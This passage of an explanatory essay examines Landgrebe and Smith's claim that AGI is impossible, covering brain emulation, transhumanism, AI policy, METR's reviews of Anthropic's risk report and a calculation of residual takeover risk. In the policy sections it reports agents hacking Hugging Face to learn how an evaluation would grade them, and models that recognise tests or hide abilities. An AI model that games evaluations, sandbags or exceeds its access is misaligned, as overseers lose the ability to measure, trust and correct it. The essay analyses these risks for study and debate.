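Simon replies that "emulate a brain" could mean reproducing one particular brain or producing a brain of the same general kind. In his analogy, forecasters cannot say far in advance which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can produce a model hurricane that behaves the way hurricanes do. Even if nobody can build a model of Simon that would make all his choices, that does not prevent anyone from building a different mind with human-level intelligence.

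He adds that the same difficulty arises with artificial neural networks. Nobody can duplicate a particular network without the exact strengths of its connections, since one slightly stronger connection could change a few decisions and everything that follows. Yet these networks run on computers, so being hard to copy is not evidence that something is not a computer.

Simon argues that a new machine mind would not be unintelligent merely because it differed from every human one. He compares it to the SP-1200, a machine that hip-hop producers used in the 1980s. The SP-1200 placed drumbeats on a coarse grid and could not capture the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. Its music sounded different as a result, but it was still music. To rule out machine intelligence, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the differences make a machine mind unintelligent, and not merely unlike a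 human one.

They did not address this comparison when they answered Simon in 2024. They could reply that their first obstacle applies to all minds, since nobody knows how any brain produces intelligence. Their case against AGI would then have to rest on the general argument about complex systems, and the difficulty of measuring one person's neurons would add nothing to it. Even if no one can be uploaded, some kind of machine intelligence may still be possible. Simon leaves open whether a person could survive the change from a biological mind to a digital one.

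Mandelbaum also separates the two goals but is less hopeful about intelligence. If a copied brain had no feelings, it might have no desires, and then it might never set out to do anything. This worry applies to uploads in particular, because their makers would rely on the copied mind to have its own motives, whereas engineers who design a machine can give it a task.

### How far brain emulation has come

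Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In the mouse, researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, and they have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up at least two billion terabytes.

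Costs have fallen sharply, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm diagram to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, according to Hi-News.ru's *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга* (2026), so at that price its diagram would cost $8.6 trillion. (The German paper gives the brain only about four billion neurons, a mistake that makes uploading look easier than it is.)

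Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them. Mapping uses dead tissue, which researchers can slice and photograph for as long as they like, but recording needs a living brain. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals. They propose to learn from small animals how a brain's structure determines its activity, then infer the activity of larger brains from their structure. Landgrebe and Smith's first obstacle implies that this plan will fail for humans, but the research has not gone far enough to test that.

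The most striking recent result is an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, which the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed publicly in March 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the program, which has 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections, wired as in a real fly. Each neuron is a very simple model that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total is high enough. The program controls a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. But the program cannot form memories, because it has no rules for changing its connections.

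According to the German paper, mathematics can describe only tiny aspects of a nervous system, such as reflexes. The simulated fly is some evidence against this, since a crude model of a complex system's wiring produced several kinds of recognisable behaviour. But a fly does not need to learn how to groom itself, and the program lacks the first property on the paper's list, the creation of new elements with each new memory. Uploading would be a poor kind of immortality if the digital person could not remember the previous minute.

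A Stanford initiative plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, but whether the model would be useful or feasible is an open question, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A full digital twin would recreate one person's brain and keep its ability to learn and adapt, according to IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026). Hi-News.ru says that scientists cannot yet observe a living brain closely enough, gather all the data they would need, or keep the model up to date as the person changes. Landgrebe and Smith are right that uploading is far off, but these are limits of present methods, and some are easing.

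### Simulated worlds and the attack on transhumanism

In the second edition of the book, Landgrebe and Smith extend their argument from brains to worlds. They reject the idea that AI could help people "solve physics" and build a perfect simulation of reality in which they could live for ever. They also reject the idea that everyone is already living in a simulation, which Elon Musk considers highly likely. *Transhumanism Without Mind Uploading and Immortality* points out that the argument for a simulated world presupposes that computers can hold human minds.

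If they cannot, the argument fails for any simulation that runs on computers like ours. But the computer scientist Aaronson points out in *On whether we're living in a simulation* that even if our physics were uncomputable, a larger universe with uncomputable physics of its own might simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about what human beings can model, so it doesn't apply to anyone outside our universe.

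The German paper's technical argument does not depend on its closing polemic against transhumanism. Landgrebe and Smith call transhumanism an elitist, esoteric creed that offers salvation without God. They compare it to archaic religions that buried living followers with a dead leader, and trace it to a cult of the self that runs from Descartes to the gender theorist Judith Butler. They also claim that "globalists" in California invented it, although on their opening page they credit the first transhumanist programme to Julian Huxley, a British biologist, in 1957. These criticisms are irrelevant to whether uploading would work, since a quasi-religious hope can still be technically sound. More usefully, they warn that companies will be able to sell digital immortality whether or not it works, because nobody can check the result, even after the customer has died.

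## What Smith's view implies for safety research, regulation and public worry

Smith has said much more about what people need not fear than about what governments, companies or researchers should do. Readers can only infer his position on several policy questions.

### What he has said

Smith discussed public fear of AI most fully in an interview with the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Soldavini's *L'intelligenza artificiale non dominerà il mondo* (2024), where he called the fear "misplaced". He said that an AI program is an algorithm that turns one string of zeros and ones into another, and that it makes no sense to think such a thing could rule over people. He compared the worry to fears in the 1980s that computers would take over. He granted that unscrupulous people might use AI to gain power, but he thought this fear was exaggerated too, and said that people should worry more about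 the malicious than about their tools. These worries are hard to separate, since the damage a malicious person can do depends on the tools available.

Soldavini also asked whether machines could learn morality. Smith answered that they can copy simple cases, such as setting the penalty for a traffic offence, but will never replace a police officer managing traffic or a doctor on a hospital round. He said it was not for him to decide whether a human should always have the last word on using lethal weapons. He objected to the common demand that people accept an AI system's decisions only if someone can explain them. He called it "nonsense" to think that anyone can explain how an algorithm with billions of parameters gets from an input to an output.

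That is fair if an explanation has to trace every calculation, but people usually want less. A driver fined by a machine wants to know what offence it recorded and on what evidence. A bank can check whether a particular entry caused a loan application to fail by changing it and running the application again.

In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith argue for relabelling "AI ethics" as "ethics of human uses of AI", which fits their view that only people have intentions. They wrote for the Blog of the APA that, if they are right, a significant fraction of AI funding "may be money down the drain". Smith told Dormehl in 2022 that failed projects already showed this. For example, as he remembered it, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had given a contractor about $10 billion and got nothing for it. He may have been thinking of JEDI, a cloud-computing contract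 worth up to that amount, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2021. In any case, projects fail for many reasons, and companies that hope to build AGI have produced a good deal of useful narrow AI along the way.

According to Fjelland's *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), the first edition ends with about half a page on how AI will change the world. There, Landgrebe and Smith say the main challenge will be finding new occupations for people whose jobs machines have taken over. They are confident that these will appear, "as in the past", in ways nobody could have predicted. This optimism fits badly with their own theory, because an economy is a complex system, and they hold that past data about such systems guarantee nothing about the future.

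Smith does not appear to have taken a position in print on any particular AI law, a pause in AI development, or alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. He has discussed the book on many podcasts.

### What loses its point and what keeps it

One can still infer a good deal from Smith's view, and a 2023 open letter is a useful test case. In it, the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They listed four worries, as quoted by Fjelland: propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation.

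If Smith is right, machines will never replace or overpower people in the way the signatories feared, so those two worries cannot justify a pause. Propaganda and unemployment do not require AGI, so someone who agreed with Smith could support rules on either and still oppose a pause meant to prevent superintelligence.

On Smith's view, research on how to control a superintelligence is pointless because no such system can be built. But much alignment research deals with systems that already exist and sometimes cheat at their tasks. Someone who agrees with Smith might prefer to call this work quality control, but would still need it.

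Reliability matters even more if Smith is right. Landgrebe and Smith complain that AI-written code raises maintenance costs and too often causes outages, and they cite failures at Amazon in March 2026. But they also say language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. Their theory supports such reviews because it implies that machines will fail in situations unlike their training. A regulator who accepted the theory would have good reason to require testing and human oversight wherever a failure could hurt someone.

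Liability also still matters on Smith's view. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2024 that people are as responsible for the output of machine learning as they were for building Cologne Cathedral. They were denying that machines are creative, but if people deserve the credit, they presumably deserve the blame as well. It is less clear which people deserve the blame in a case like the one Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for information on how an evaluation would grade them.

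Smith's advice to worry about malicious people does not fit this case well, because nobody involved seems to have been malicious. Courts can hold a company liable for carelessness without finding malice or deciding whether a machine has a will.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, incidents like this have intensified concern about AI safety, and warnings of existential risk have increasingly reached the wider public. Landgrebe and Smith dismiss the prediction that evil, hyperintelligent machines will "switch off" mankind as extreme hyperbole. Even if they are right, people have reason to worry about the incidents.

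### Fjelland: machines may rule without intelligence

Ragnar Fjelland, a professor emeritus at the University of Bergen, accepts that AGI is impossible but not that machines will never rule the world. He is concerned about what technology does to people, and does not expect a robot revolt like the one in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* He points to surveillance in China and in democracies, and agrees with the open letter that machine-made propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs are real threats.

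Fjelland also blames the idea, which he finds common among Silicon Valley's leaders, that technological progress is inevitable. He considers this idea metaphysical and probably untenable. But he argues that if the people who build AI believe nobody can choose a different course, computers may in effect rule the world without being intelligent.

Most of his examples concern what he calls the degeneration effect, the decay of skills that people stop practising. On a flight from Newark to Buffalo, the autopilot switched itself off because the plane was losing lift. The captain pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and everyone on board died. In 1995 the satellite navigation of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* began to give false positions after its antenna moved. The ship drifted off course for thirty hours without anyone on board realising. An officer missed an important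 buoy but trusted the equipment and didn't report this, and the ship ran aground on a sandbar.

Fjelland fears that something similar will happen to reading and writing. Writing a text from scratch makes people work through what they have read and connect it, as exercises and proofs do in mathematics. Someone who leaves this to a chatbot may collect facts without understanding them, and may not notice. Fjelland calls the book brilliant and says its defect is easy to repair by changing the title and removing the last page and the subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

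In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith conceded that handing basic tasks to AI can erode human skills such as map reading, and wrote that technology can make its users stupid. They gave three reasons for leaving this out of the book. First, the book is about whether people can create intelligence, and judging the value of technology is a task for sociology. Second, every technology changes human culture, and some things disappear while others emerge. Third, most people behave in stereotyped ways and copy their peers, so technology merely moves them from one repetitive habit to another, "from the rosary to the iPhone". They added that because most people care little about intellectual matters, it doesn't matter too much how they spend their time.

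The first reason would be enough if the book dealt only with whether AGI is possible, but it also tells readers not to be afraid. The last reason is hard to reconcile with the concession that technology can make people stupid. It also doesn't apply to pilots and ships' officers, whose skills matter to everyone on board.

The reply does not mention surveillance or propaganda, though Landgrebe and Smith list similar dangers in their chapter on Sam Harris. So they and Fjelland largely agree that people can do serious harm with narrow AI. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten agrees, and adds that people don't need AGI to automate decisions so that they happen too fast for humans to follow, or to remove the spare capacity that protects a society when something breaks.

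### The reviewer's inversion

The same reviewer suggests that the argument could instead be used to conclude that alignment is impossible. People build things they do not understand all the time, so complexity may not prevent them from building intelligent machines, but it may prevent them from proving that the machines are safe. On this reading, intelligent systems "will forever defy attempts at formal safety guarantees".

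Landgrebe and Smith could answer that every machine is a logic system, so no machine can be too complex for mathematics. But a proof of safety also has to cover the machine's surroundings, such as a hospital, a market or a person trying to trick it, and these are complex systems.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that good test results do not guarantee good performance in use, and that developers would learn to game any test of reliability. Both points must apply to a machine's good behaviour as much as to its skill. If Smith is also right about explanations, people could not establish a system's safety by examining how it works either.

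The inversion does not by itself show that dangerous AI is possible. The reviewer must also assume that people can build intelligence without a mathematical model of it, which Landgrebe and Smith deny. Engineers in many other fields also work without formal guarantees. Landgrebe and Smith remarked in 2024 that no mathematical model exists for how tyres slow a car through friction, and that there must be some way to test a machine, but not necessarily a mathematical one.

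Unlike a tyre, however, an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested, and it might then behave better than it would in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

### A reason for calm that can expire

In that August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its first claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do things without anyone noticing. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October.

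In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their fairly brief review relied only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

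METR's reviewers and Smith are both reassured by what machines cannot do, but METR was judging particular models at a particular time, while Smith means every machine that anyone will ever build. Anthropic warns that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. METR again judged that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

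Unlike Smith's reason for calm, METR's can therefore stop being valid, so somebody has to keep checking it. If Smith is right, the permanence of his reason is a great advantage, because one good argument settles the matter for all future machines. If he is wrong, we will get little warning from his theory, because he can class almost any new achievement as narrow AI, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

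The faults that Landgrebe and Smith find in benchmarks are a problem for METR's approach, but not all of them support Smith's view. Inflated scores could lead evaluators to overestimate the danger, but they would underestimate it if a model detected a test and hid its abilities.

### The risk that remains

How much risk is left for someone who finds Smith's argument convincing but not certain? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to work this out. They were writing about disasters such as those that some people feared from particle accelerators, and not about Smith. Their point is that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated it on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

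P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

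Ord and colleagues treat claims that a catastrophe is "completely impossible" as a special case, in which P(X | A) is zero. Let X be a catastrophic takeover by an AGI. Someone who is 95% confident in the impossibility argument, and who puts the risk at 5% if the argument is wrong, gets

0 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25%, which is 1 in 400. These numbers are only illustrative. With 99% confidence the result would be 1 in 2,000, and with 50% it would be 1 in 40. The 5% is open to dispute as well, since a flaw in the argument would not mean that anyone will build AGI, or that AGI would be dangerous. And the first term is zero only because X is limited to AGI. Catastrophes that people might cause with narrow AI would come on top.

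Even for an argument about mathematics, 95% seems generous, given the objections of William Rapaport and Jonathan Simon. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all checked papers as carefully as the best journals do, and many other papers have flaws that don't require retraction. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is much more disputed than a typical paper, and it contains no proof of its central claim.

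Smith has avoided giving a figure for how certain he is. According to a transcript in Kinsella's *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence*, the interviewer Adam Haman asked both authors whether they were 100% certain. Smith replied that this did not matter, because "you only ever achieve greatness through bravery", and that it would be boring to say that they might be wrong. He also declared that no machine will ever beat people at poker if the players can see one another. Bold claims like these are useful in research because they give others something definite to refute. But the difference between 95% and 100% certainty matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on safety.

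Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument would reduce the remaining risk. One with a 90% chance of ruling out a takeover by itself would cut the risk from 1 in 400 to 1 in 4,000. Landgrebe and Smith's other argument, that machines have no will, rests partly on the impossibility argument, so a flaw there would probably undermine both. A machine could also do great damage without a will.

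Whether a 1 in 400 risk is worth acting on depends on what must be given up to reduce it. Governments spend large sums on assessing asteroid impacts, although experts put the yearly probability of a large one at about one in a billion. But the reviewer for Astral Codex Ten points out that engineered viruses and 13,000 nuclear warheads already exist, and that time spent on AI can't be spent on other problems. A 1 in 400 risk could justify safety research and regular testing of new models. Halting AI development would need a stronger case, because it would also delay the benefits Smith expects from narrow AI.
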